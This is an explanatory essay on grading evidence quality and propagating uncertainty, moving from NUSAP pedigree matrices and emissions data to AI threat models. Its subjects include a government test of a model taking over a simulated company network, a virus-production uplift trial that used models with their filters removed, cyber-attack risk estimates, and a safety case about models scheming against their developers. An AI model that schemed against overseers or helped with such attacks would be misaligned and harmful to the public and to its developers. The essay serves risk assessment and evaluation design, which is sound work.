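The one-line form is 20 attempts/year ±50% [0.5] {3,2,1,2}. Costanza and colleagues calculate the assessment, which they call the *grade*, from the pedigree. They also allow a short form with only the numeral and the grade, for officials who don't need the rest.

In NUSAP notation, a 1980s forecast that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over 40 years becomes 3 °C ±50% [0.5]. The 0.5 grades the knowledge behind the forecast, which the original range did not show. It comes from three scores of 2 out of 4, because the forecasters had computer models but no complete theory, their data were mostly calculated instead of measured, and their peers moderately accepted the result.

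### Scoring a pedigree

A pedigree matrix is a table of criteria with a description of each level, so that different people score in roughly the same way. Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, used four criteria for emissions data. In paraphrase, their levels are:

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
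|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measures the quantity itself | Many direct measurements | Best practice in the field | Agrees or disagrees with independent measurements of the same quantity |
| 3 | Measures something very close to it | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Independent measurements of a closely related quantity |
| 2 | Measures something well correlated with it | Figures derived from a model or other data | Acceptable, though experts only partly agree that it is reliable | Comparison with measurements that are not independent |
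| 1 | Measures something weakly correlated with it | An educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | A weak or indirect check |
| 0 | No clear connection | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | No check |

The validation column records what kind of comparison somebody has made. A comparison that went badly should change the number or its spread.

Suppose the developer's assessors took the figure of 20 attempts from insurance claims. Most companies that face a serious attempt file a claim, so the proxy scores 3. The assessors had to scale up the claims to cover uninsured companies, so the figure is derived data, which scores 2. They invented the scaling method themselves and nobody knows how reliable it is, so method scores 1. They compared the result with police figures, but the police had used some of the same claims, so validation scores 2. The total is 8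 out of 16, or 0.5.

Assessors choose criteria to suit the subject. Costanza and colleagues score the theory behind a number, its data and how far other experts accept it. For an energy model, van der Sluijs and colleagues added theoretical understanding to their own four criteria, because the theory of how energy systems change was still at an early stage.

### Finding the weak inputs that matter

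A low score is only a problem if the input affects the result. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plot each input on a *diagnostic diagram*. The vertical axis shows how much the input influences the result, and the horizontal axis shows its strength, which is its average pedigree score on a scale from 0 to 1. Strength decreases from left to right, so the inputs that most need work are at the top right. An input at the top left may contribute a large spread, but the knowledge behind it is strong, and the spread probably reflects real variation.

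Their simplest case was the yearly emission of solvent vapours from paint in the Netherlands. Analysts calculated it from sales and import statistics and from assumptions about how much solvent imported paint contains and how much thinner painters add. In interviews, experts discussed the weaknesses of each input, scored its pedigree and gave a probability distribution for its value. Van der Sluijs and colleagues then simulated the total many times with values drawn from these distributions. In 95% of the draws, the total was within 15% of the average, 52,000 tonnes.

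Six of the 12 inputs in the table of scores had a strength of only about 0.3, and all six scored 0 for validation. The narrow 15% range made the quantity look better known than it was, because it depended on experts' distributions for numbers that nobody had checked. On the diagram, the assumed solvent content of imported paint was the most problematic input. Other important inputs were the use of thinner in industry, imports too small to appear in the statistics, and paint that might have been counted in both the sales and import figures. The exercise gave the analysts a short list of things to investigate, which the range could not have done.

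The second case was an energy model with 300 variables that helped to produce the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios. The researchers varied the inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 times their usual values to see which affected projected carbon dioxide emissions. At a workshop, 19 experts in three groups considered 39 parameters, sorted into 18 clusters. They discussed each parameter together but scored it individually. Three inputs were influential but based on fairly weak knowledge: population growth, shifts in the make-up of the economy, and gains in energy efficiency that happen without a rise in prices.

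This case also showed a limit of the diagram. One input, which described how the cost of nuclear fuel rises as supplies run down, had very little evidence behind it and only a moderate influence on the result. Van der Sluijs and colleagues point out that when knowledge is this weak, the model may represent the process badly, and a better representation might give the input more influence. The vertical axis shows influence as calculated by the model, so an input can look unimportant because too little is known about it to model it well.

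Their third case concerned chains of models behind the Dutch government's environmental forecasts. The participants scored assumptions instead of numbers. They asked, among other things, whether an assumption was plausible, whether other experts would have made it, whether alternatives existed, and whether the analysts' interests or a shortage of time had affected the choice. For a forecast of the growing season, the researchers found 23 assumptions and the participants picked seven to examine. Of the influential assumptions, the weakest were the choice of climate model and the suitability of the scenarios for economic growth and emissions. Testing an assumption often means building a new model, so the participants had to estimate its influence by judgement, and both axes of the diagram therefore rested on opinion.

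In 2003, the Dutch environmental assessment agency adopted guidance that included NUSAP in its catalogue of methods. Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues (2008) reported in *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* that the agency's reports had become better at communicating uncertainty, although some projects still did not use the guidance fully. This is weak evidence for NUSAP itself, because NUSAP was only one of the methods in the guidance, and the writers included developers of the guidance and agency staff.

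EFSA commissioned a trial of NUSAP before it wrote its 2018 guidance. *Uncertainty assessment using the NUSAP approach* (2015) describes how outside contractors applied NUSAP to a model that ranks combinations of plant foods and disease-causing microbes by their importance for public health. Experts at a workshop scored 16 assumptions on plausibility, agreement among peers, the availability of alternatives and the effect of practical limits such as time. The contractors found the method very helpful for understanding where the uncertainty in the rankings came from, and they recommended training for experts, consistent terms and attention to practicality. They did not test whether this understanding made the rankings more accurate.

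### Grading a calculated result

Most numbers in a risk assessment are calculated from other numbers, so Costanza and colleagues proposed rules for combining grades. The grade of a sum is the average of its parts' grades, weighted by size. The grade of a product is the lowest grade among its factors. In the extortion case, the expected loss is a product, so its grade can be no higher than that of its lowest-graded input. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can halve the grade, because small errors in each can be large relative to the difference.

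They applied these rules to an earlier study of the value of Louisiana wetlands. The study had added up what people would pay for fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection to get $168.78 per acre per year. It put question marks beside the value of keeping the wetlands available for future use and the value of knowing that they exist.

Costanza and colleagues replaced the question marks with $500 ±50%, a rough figure from studies of other places, and gave it a grade of 0.2. The total became about $700 ±40%, with a grade of 0.3. Around three-quarters of the new total came from its least reliable part, which the original table had left out while reporting its own total to the cent.

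A second method, which valued the wetlands by the solar energy their plants capture, also gave about $700, with a grade of 0.5. Costanza and colleagues thought two independent methods were unlikely to agree by chance, so they graded the average at 0.6, higher than either method alone. That grade was generous, because the agreement depends on the $500 entry, which scored 0 out of 4 for its data. Without it, the first method gives about $170, a quarter of the second method's figure. They then converted the yearly value into a lump sum using a discount rate, which is also very uncertain, and the result had a spread of ±80% and a grade of 0.4.

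### Turning scores into a spread

NUSAP keeps spread and pedigree separate, but life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, links them by estimating spread from quality scores. Analysts do this because few of the thousands of inputs in its databases have enough measurements to give a spread.

In *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, Weidema and Wesnæs (1996) adapted the pedigree matrix for such inventories and tried it on the energy needed to make a kilogram of rye bread. The large database ecoinvent later adopted a version of it. These matrices usually run from 1 (best) to 5, whereas higher scores are better in NUSAP. Official bodies still use data-quality scores. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has a method for scoring the data behind a labelling programme for purchasing (EPA, 2024).

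To get from scores to a spread, analysts look up a factor for each score. GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a guide for companies that calculate greenhouse-gas emissions, gives these:

| Score | Match in technology | Match in time | Match in place | Precision | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Fair | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
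| Good | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Very good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A factor of 1.00 adds no uncertainty. If U₁ to U₅ are the five factors, and U_b is a basic factor for uncertainty that remains even in good data, the combined factor is

F = exp √[(ln U₁)² + (ln U₂)² + (ln U₃)² + (ln U₄)² + (ln U₅)² + (ln U_b)²]

The analyst divides the central estimate by F to get the lower end of a 95% interval and multiplies it by F to get the upper end. This assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity can't be negative, and its uncertainty is symmetric in ratios, so it is as likely to be less than half the central estimate as more than twice it.

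Suppose an input has very good precision, good completeness (1.05), a poor match in place (1.10), a fair match in time (1.20) and a fair match in technology (1.50). If we leave out the basic factor for now, the squared logarithms are about 0.002, 0.009, 0.033 and 0.164. They add up to 0.209, which has a square root of 0.457 and gives an F of 1.58. A central value of 100 then ranges from about 63 to 158. The technology factor supplies 79% of the sum, so even perfect scores on everything else would only reduce F to 1.50.

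The basic factor can matter more than all the scores combined. For electricity it is 1.05, which leaves F at 1.58. For transport it is 2.00, which raises F to 2.29 and widens the range to 44–229.

Mistakes at this stage are easy to miss, and GHG Protocol's own worked example appears to give an interval that is far too narrow. It estimates the emissions from printing 50,000 pages at 155 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, with an interval of 141 to 170 kg. But the contributions in its table add up to a variance of 0.14 on the logarithmic scale. The square root of 0.14 is 0.37. Doubling that for a 95% interval and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 2.1, or a range of roughly 70 to 330 kg.

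The factors have little evidence behind them. GHG Protocol acknowledges that they ultimately come from expert judgement. Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, report that the factors used in version 2 of ecoinvent came from experts and had no documented empirical basis.

In *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, Ciroth (2012) tried to derive better uncertainty factors from data by measuring how much more figures varied when they matched the case less closely. The results depended heavily on the data source. For a score of 3 on geographical match, one comparison gave a factor of 1.02 to 1.03, another 1.08 and another 1.48. For a score of 3 on technological match, two transport databases gave 1.07 and 1.65. Ciroth preferred 1.65 because the other database listed identical emissions for many different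 vehicles, which seemed unrealistic. Most of the data came from transport, and Ciroth called the new factors tentative.

The new factors also use a different scale. Ciroth gives them as geometric standard deviations, but the formula above takes their squares, so the new 1.65 has to enter the formula as 1.65², or 2.72. On its own, that factor gives a range of 37 to 272 around a value of 100. An analyst who copied 1.65 directly into the formula would get 61 to 165 and would not see anything wrong.

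### Objections to the scores

Raters may disagree. In *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory* (Weidema, 1998), seven people scored the same ten datasets. They gave the same score in most cases, and most differences were between neighbouring levels. This is encouraging, but the test was small, one of the matrix's inventors ran it, and it used industrial data with fairly concrete descriptions. A difference of one level can also matter when the scores are converted into a spread. In the worked example, rating the match in technology "good" instead of "fair" would narrow the range from 63–158 to 76–132.

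Agreement is harder to reach on less concrete subjects. In the energy workshop, a single expert's low score sometimes changed the overall assessment of a parameter considerably. Van der Sluijs and colleagues drew the lowest and highest scores on the same chart so that readers could see the gap, which an average would have hidden.

Averaging the scores is also a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels without fixing the distance between them. Nobody has shown that moving from crude speculation to an educated guess improves a number as much as moving from a small sample to a large one. A number scored 4, 4, 0 and 0 has the same average as one scored 2 on all four criteria, although the first might come from excellent measurements of the wrong thing. In the paint study, sales figures for two sectors had a strength of 0.7 even though they scored 0 for validation. Costanza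 and colleagues warn that the grade is a suggestive index and not a measured quantity, but they then add, weight and multiply it as if it were measured. Reporting the lowest score beside the average would at least reveal the zeros.

The criteria can also overlap. Old data, for example, often describe old technology. When Ciroth looked for data to represent a score of 4 on technology, the sample included cars built before the first European emission standard, which would also score badly for age. The formula for F assumes that the five indicators are independent, as Weidema and Wesnæs presented them, so one flaw would add to the spread twice. The proposed matrix for version 3 of ecoinvent dropped a sixth criterion, sample size, because the basic factor already allowed for it. Ciroth left a full analysis of such correlations for later work.

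The most fundamental objection is that a good procedure can produce a wrong number. Lord Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the Earth's age followed from the accepted physics of the time and might have scored well for theory. If a matrix scores peer acceptance, a correct result that most experts still reject also gets low marks. To find out whether pedigree predicts accuracy, researchers would have to score many estimates before the true values were known and then check whether the low-scoring ones had larger errors. Ciroth's comparisons of how much data vary across vehicles and countries are a step in that direction, but they don't measure how far scored estimates were from the true values.

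### The value of the discussion

Defenders of NUSAP reply that the discussion matters more than the total score. At their workshop on assumptions, van der Sluijs and colleagues had participants exchange arguments for high and low scores, so that each could correct the others' blind spots. They did not ask for a consensus, because they regard disagreement among experts as part of the uncertainty. The paint study supports their case. Working through the inputs brought out five disputable assumptions, 15 possible sources of error and four reasons why people supplying the data might want to bias it, all of which would be useful to know even if nobody had added up the scores.

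This defence is convincing when scoring is used to find weak evidence and decide what to study next. It does not cover turning the scores into a spread, which keeps only the numbers and loses the discussion. Readers who were not in the room also miss the discussion unless the assessors write down what the participants said. For each important input, the assessors should publish the score on every criterion, the range across raters and a sentence of explanation. A reviewer who knows that the police figures and the insurance claims share a source can then challenge the validation score for the 20 attempts directly, which would be impossible if the assessors published only a 0.5. A developer would also have to rewrite the level descriptions to fit tests of AI systems.

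## Scoring the evidence in an AI threat model

The pedigree matrix for emissions data has no criterion for the age of the evidence. That omission matters little when the quantity changes slowly, but a test of an AI model can be out of date within months, because developers replace their models and people find better ways to use them. The test may also measure a proxy, because no one is allowed to cause the actual harm for a test, and the company that ran it may want to sell the model. A matrix for AI evidence therefore needs criteria for the test's age, how closely it represents the harm, and the tester's independence.

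No one seems to have published a 0-to-4 matrix of this kind. The nearest scheme is in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. In it, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". No study had high validity outside the experiment.

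### Five criteria

The matrix below is an illustration constructed for this purpose, and nobody has tested it.

| Score | Closeness to the real harm | Amount and directness of data | Rigour of method | Independent checking | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The harm itself, or a complete rehearsal in realistic conditions | Enough direct measurements to settle the claim | A comparison planned in advance, with assessors who do not know which group they are judging | A second outside organisation got a similar result | The current model, with the tools its users will have |
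| 3 | Real people or working systems, with some steps simplified or left out | Direct measurements, but too few to settle the claim | A sound design with known weaknesses | An outside organisation ran the test or reanalysed the raw data | The current model with different tools, or a nearly identical version |
| 2 | A simulation of one stage | Figures derived from other measurements | A reasonable design of disputed reliability | Outsiders reviewed the reasoning but could not test the result | An older model, but the result is still a useful guide to the current one |
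| 1 | A test of a related skill | Educated guesses | A first attempt of unknown reliability | A separate team under the same managers checked it | An older model, and later changes could overturn the result |
| 0 | No clear connection | Speculation | No record of the method | Nobody checked it except the team that produced it | Unknown model or date |

The two lowest levels of checking, self-assessment and assessment by another team in the same reporting line, follow *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. *R-BED* also says that independence does not make evidence correct, so checking and method have separate columns.

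Assessors have to state the claim before they score the evidence, because the same data may be enough to support one claim but not another. In an example from *R-BED*, a tester who sees no failures in 29 trials can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Scores also need a date, because the evidence becomes less current as models change.

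### Three pieces of evidence

The first item is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network in April 2026. The second is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The third is an expert estimate from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scores below are for a developer deciding in October 2026 whether to release a new model.

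| Evidence | Claim | Closeness | Data | Method | Checking | Currency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's network test | How often a model can take over a company network from inside | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Trial by Hong and colleagues | How much AI models help novices with the laboratory work of producing a virus | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Expert estimate from Murray and colleagues | The chance that criminals with AI help pass one stage of a ransomware attack | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

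AISI's network test scores 2 for closeness because it used a simulated network without active defenders. Data scores 3 because the ten runs are direct measurements but leave the completion rate uncertain by tens of percentage points. Method also scores 3, since the design was sound but performance was still improving at the token limit. Checking scores 3 because a government body ran the test, and a 4 would require somebody else to repeat it. Currency scores 2. The model is no longer new, but if it could complete the attack in April, a stronger model probably can too.

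**The expert estimate.** Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely criminals with an AI system of a given ability would be to pass each stage of an attack on a small company. The researchers measured ability using the 40 hacking-competition puzzles in Cybench and the 40 real software flaws in BountyBench. Solving these is a skill related to breaking into a company, so the evidence scores 1 for closeness.

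Data also score 1. Attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet, so Murray and colleagues found few success rates for particular stages and types of attacker, and the experts had to rely largely on judgement. Method scores 2 because the interview method has a track record, but using it to turn puzzle scores into the chance of a real break-in is new. Checking scores 2 because the experts discussed one another's reasoning, but nobody could compare their answers with real attacks.

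Currency scores 2 because the experts also gave estimates for tasks that no AI system could yet solve. An assessor can look up the estimate for a stronger model, but it does not account for later changes in criminals' methods or companies' defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work, without guidance, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

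The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

Closeness scores 3 because the participants did real laboratory work, but the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks. A score of 4 may be impossible to reach, because nobody should rehearse a biological attack to improve a score, and Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically.

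The trial scores 3 for data because only nine people completed the core sequence. It scores 4 for method because Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. It scores 3 for checking because an organisation outside the AI companies ran it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of two funders, but the funders had no authority over the design. The trial scores 1 for currency, and both that score and the result need a longer explanation.

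### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. When very few people succeed in either group, even a large real effect may not produce a significant difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

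The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results point towards some uplift. On one of the three core tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

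A statistical model pooled the results from all five tasks. It estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The model also gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

This estimate uses more of the data, but Hong and colleagues made it post hoc, after low completion rates had weakened the planned analysis. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for success on one to be evidence about success on another. The estimate suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than no benefit, though no benefit remains possible.

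A developer that cites the trial as proof of "no uplift" is therefore wrong. *R-BED*'s rule for rates also works here. It counts a claim as supported only if the upper end of the interval is no higher than a limit fixed before the test. Suppose the developer had set a limit of 2, meaning it could accept AI at most doubling novices' success on a typical task. The upper end is 2.62, so the claim that uplift is acceptable would be unresolved, which *R-BED* distinguishes from safe. With a limit of 3, the claim would have been supported, but only for the models in the trial.

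Those models date from mid-2025. Just after it ended, the trial would have scored 3 or 4 for currency and 4 for method, and its method score is still 4. The trial was well designed, so it is a reliable record of what those models did for those people, but it can't show what later models would do. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better models and more practised users could change both. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

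The trial scores lower for currency than AISI's test because a stronger model may give a lot of help even where an older one gave little, whereas an older model's success remains evidence about stronger ones. The 2.62 is therefore not an upper limit for a model released in October 2026.

### Strength-of-knowledge ratings

Risk scientists often use a simpler rating. In 2009, Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed criteria for calling the knowledge behind a risk judgement strong, moderate or weak. Knowledge is strong if people understand the process well and have accurate models of it, there are plenty of reliable data, the assumptions are very reasonable, and experts broadly agree. It is weak if even one of these four conditions fails badly, for example because the assumptions greatly simplify reality. Anything in between is moderate.

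Wilson and colleagues applied these criteria to an AI system that ranks job applicants. They compared its treatment of equally qualified white and Black men and found that it broke the 80% standard in about 55% of cases, with a 95% interval of only 54% to 57%. They still rated the knowledge as weak, partly because the tests simplified the applications and left out human reviewers. The result also depended on the choice of standard, since another common threshold would have lowered the figure from 55% to 21%, far outside the interval.

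They add that the rating does not measure the quality of the assessment, since a careful team should report weak knowledge when its subject is poorly understood, and good data may be available even to a careless team. The trial's separate scores for method (4) and currency (1) reflect a similar distinction.

All three items in the table would probably get a strength-of-knowledge rating of weak. AISI's network test left out defenders, Hong and colleagues report no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful, and the data behind the expert estimate are poor. If every item gets the same rating, the developer can't tell which one to improve. The matrix shows that the trial needs newer models and the network test needs defenders. But it has no criterion for expert agreement or for how well anyone understands the process, and decision-makers can take in one word more easily than five scores.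 An assessment could give them the rating with a reason and keep the matrix in the technical record.

### Where the scores mislead

The trial has the highest total in the table, although it is the least useful of the three for judging a new model. A high total can even hide a score of 0 for closeness to the claim. Suppose the developer in the extortion case tests whether its agent refuses to help with ransomware, and cites the result as evidence of how much the agent could help someone who had got round its refusals. The test might score 4 each for data, method, checking and currency but 0 for closeness, and its total of 16 would still be higher than any in the table.

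Uuk and colleagues prevent this by labelling a finding "speculative" if any of its grades is "insufficient", however good the others are. They acknowledge that a worrying result from an artificial experiment therefore gets the same label as a study that found nothing. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a method for assessing software businesses, is less strict. It limits confidence to the lower of two figures, one for the quality of the evidence and one for the agreement between separate assessments. But the quality figure is a weighted average, so good data can still make up for low relevance to the question.

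Assessors could instead choose a minimum score for each criterion based on the claim being assessed, before they see any scores. For a claim that a new model is safe to release, they might require at least 2 for currency. The trial would then not count as evidence for that claim, though it could still help them design the next trial.

Good scores on several items can also give false reassurance if the items share a source. Tests that all give the model the same poor instructions can all miss the same dangerous ability, even if each test gets five good scores. Safety arguments that share an assumption can have the same problem.

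*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such an overlap in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. Outside reviewers found that the items of evidence were not independent. For each claim, two reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The review also calls the likelihood judgements this requires highly subjective.

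Even evidence from outside a company may depend on that company's data. Murray and colleagues, for example, represented the best AI of the time with a Cybench score that Anthropic had reported for its own model. An assessor who cited both that score and a risk figure calculated from it would count one measurement twice. Each item in the matrix should therefore have a note naming the source of its data and any other items that use the same data.

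Redacted evidence is harder to score. Suppose a developer names the model it tested and describes its method, but withholds the tasks, the results and the reviewers' report. An outsider might give method 3 and currency 4, but closeness, data and checking could each be from 0 to 4, so the total could be from 7 to 19. Scoring the gaps as 0 would penalise the developer for withholding details that could help an attacker, while accepting the developer's own scores would turn an outside review into self-assessment.

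Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation combined with tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. A reviewer with full access could then publish the five scores and a short reason for each, without the dangerous details. Everyone else should leave the hidden criteria blank and report the range.

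## Carrying uncertainty through a quantified AI threat model

The expert estimate with the lowest total in that comparison is one of dozens used in a larger calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain how to turn such estimates into a yearly loss with a range around it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The same team applied the method in the cyber study that supplied the estimate.

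### From a scenario to a yearly loss

In the first of the method's six steps, assessors choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. Published classifications of each give 560 combinations, so assessors drop the unrealistic ones and favour attacks that have been common. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues kept nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

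The threat model then breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. Narrow stages are easier to match with a test, but experts may each imagine a different way through one, and their combined answers may then not correspond to any attack that could really happen.

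The third step is to estimate a baseline for every factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. The records are often poor. In one ransomware baseline, the chance of running malicious code on the victim's computers is 50%, with a range of 20% to 90% and the note "source material is weak". To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but when that 50% was raised to 85%, he called it only "a little high" and suggested 60%. The test is little evidence that reviewers would catch small errors, because it involved large errors and a single reviewer who had been told to expect them.

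Fourth, the assessors choose test results to represent the AI system's ability. The team kept two of about two dozen cyber benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which have fixed scoring, realistic tasks and room for systems to improve. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates depend on extrapolation from hacking tasks.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for an AI system that reliably solves tasks up to a given difficulty and mostly fails at harder ones. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again without having to agree. This form of expert elicitation, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), aims to reduce overconfidence, but it is slow. The scenario of ransomware against small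 companies has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to estimate 50 values, each with its own range. The team approached 43 experts, nine accepted, and they covered only that scenario.

Finally, a computer fits a distribution to each set of answers. For a quantity such as the number of attempts, the distribution's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its lowest and highest values and m is the most likely value. If the distribution for the extortion case runs from 10 to 60 attempts with a peak at 20, the mean is (10 + 80 + 60)/6 = 25. This is higher than the best guess of 20, so an assessor who multiplied best guesses would understate the expected loss. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times.

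### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues ran each model at three settings: attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best systems of October 2025, and attackers with a system that solves every task in both benchmarks. For the middle setting, they used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. To cover all nine scenarios, they also used five simulated experts, each a copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional profile.

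Seven of the nine models gave a higher expected loss with 2025 AI than without it, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Estimates were significantly higher still for a system that solves every task. The other two models, which cover ransomware against large companies and state espionage, gave a lower expected loss with 2025 AI.

Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. The simulated experts judged that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The second reason reflects how the estimates were made rather than any change in crime. Suppose the baseline for attempts again runs from 10 to 60 with a peak at 20, which gives a mean of 25. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to 21 but gives a range of only 15 to 27. The mean falls to 21, and the expected loss falls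 with it, even though the best guess has risen. This happens only because the second range is narrower. Assessors who report a change in risk therefore need to produce both ranges by the same procedure.

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of its values. The error bars in the study's charts show only this middle half, divided by the average baseline, so they leave out half of the distribution and all the uncertainty about the baseline. A reader who took them for 95% intervals would be far too confident.

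In almost every model, the spread of the yearly loss grew with the AI system's ability. Some of this growth may be arithmetic, because doubling every possible loss also doubles the spread. But the human experts' distributions also developed heavier tails, with extreme losses lying further out relative to the middle half of the distribution. That is reasonable, since nobody had seen a system that could solve every task. The tails of the simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern.

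Murray and colleagues compared the full distribution of losses with the distribution that would remain if one factor were known, and found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the spread. A developer therefore can't expect to settle the total by measuring only one of them, such as the number of attackers.

The factor that contributed most to the increase in losses also differed between scenarios, although it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Because the factors multiply, the team measured each one's share of the increase by the logarithm of its own increase. For example, if AI doubled the attempts and quadrupled the chance of success, the loss would rise eightfold, and attempts would account for a third of the rise on the logarithmic scale.

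### When the stages share a cause

Suppose the assessors in the extortion case know so little that they treat the success rate of each of the three stages as equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each rate averages 0.5. If the rates are independent, the mean chance of passing all three stages is 0.5³ = 12.5%.

But an AI system that helps at one stage may well help at the others. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that a system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If the rates are perfectly correlated, they are all 0.1 or all 0.9, and the mean of their product is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2 = 36.5%.

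| Result for 20 attempts a year | Rates independent | Rates move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chance that an attempt passes all three stages | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Expected successes | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Chance of at least one success | 50% | 51% |
| Chance of five or more | 13% | 50% |

The chance of at least one success hardly changes, so an assessor who reported only that figure would miss the problem. The lowest and highest possible success rates are 0.1% and 72.9% in both columns, but the chance of the highest one rises from one in eight to one in two. For cases in between, if ρ is the correlation between each pair of rates and high and low rates remain symmetrical, the mean is 12.5% + ρ × 24%. A correlation of 0.5 gives a mean of 24.5%.

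Murray and colleagues capture some of this dependence by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert. If half the experts said 0.1 for every stage and the other half said 0.9, their method would correctly give 36.5%, whereas picking a new expert for each stage would give 12.5%. Their method doesn't help if every expert is unsure whether the value is 0.1 or 0.9.

To capture the dependence between stages, the method relies on the wording of its questions, which ask for the chance of passing each stage given that the attack passed the one before. An expert who thinks the success rates are equally likely to be very high or very low should start at 50%. Passing a stage is evidence that the rates are high, so the expert should raise the answer to 82% for the second stage and 89% for the third. Multiplying the three gives 36.5%. An expert who overlooks this evidence will say 50% each time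 and arrive at 12.5%. Interviewers should therefore ask at each stage whether the success so far changes the expert's view of the AI system. Even then, only the mean will be right, because separate draws around the three answers won't reproduce the even chance of very high or very low rates.

The method also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

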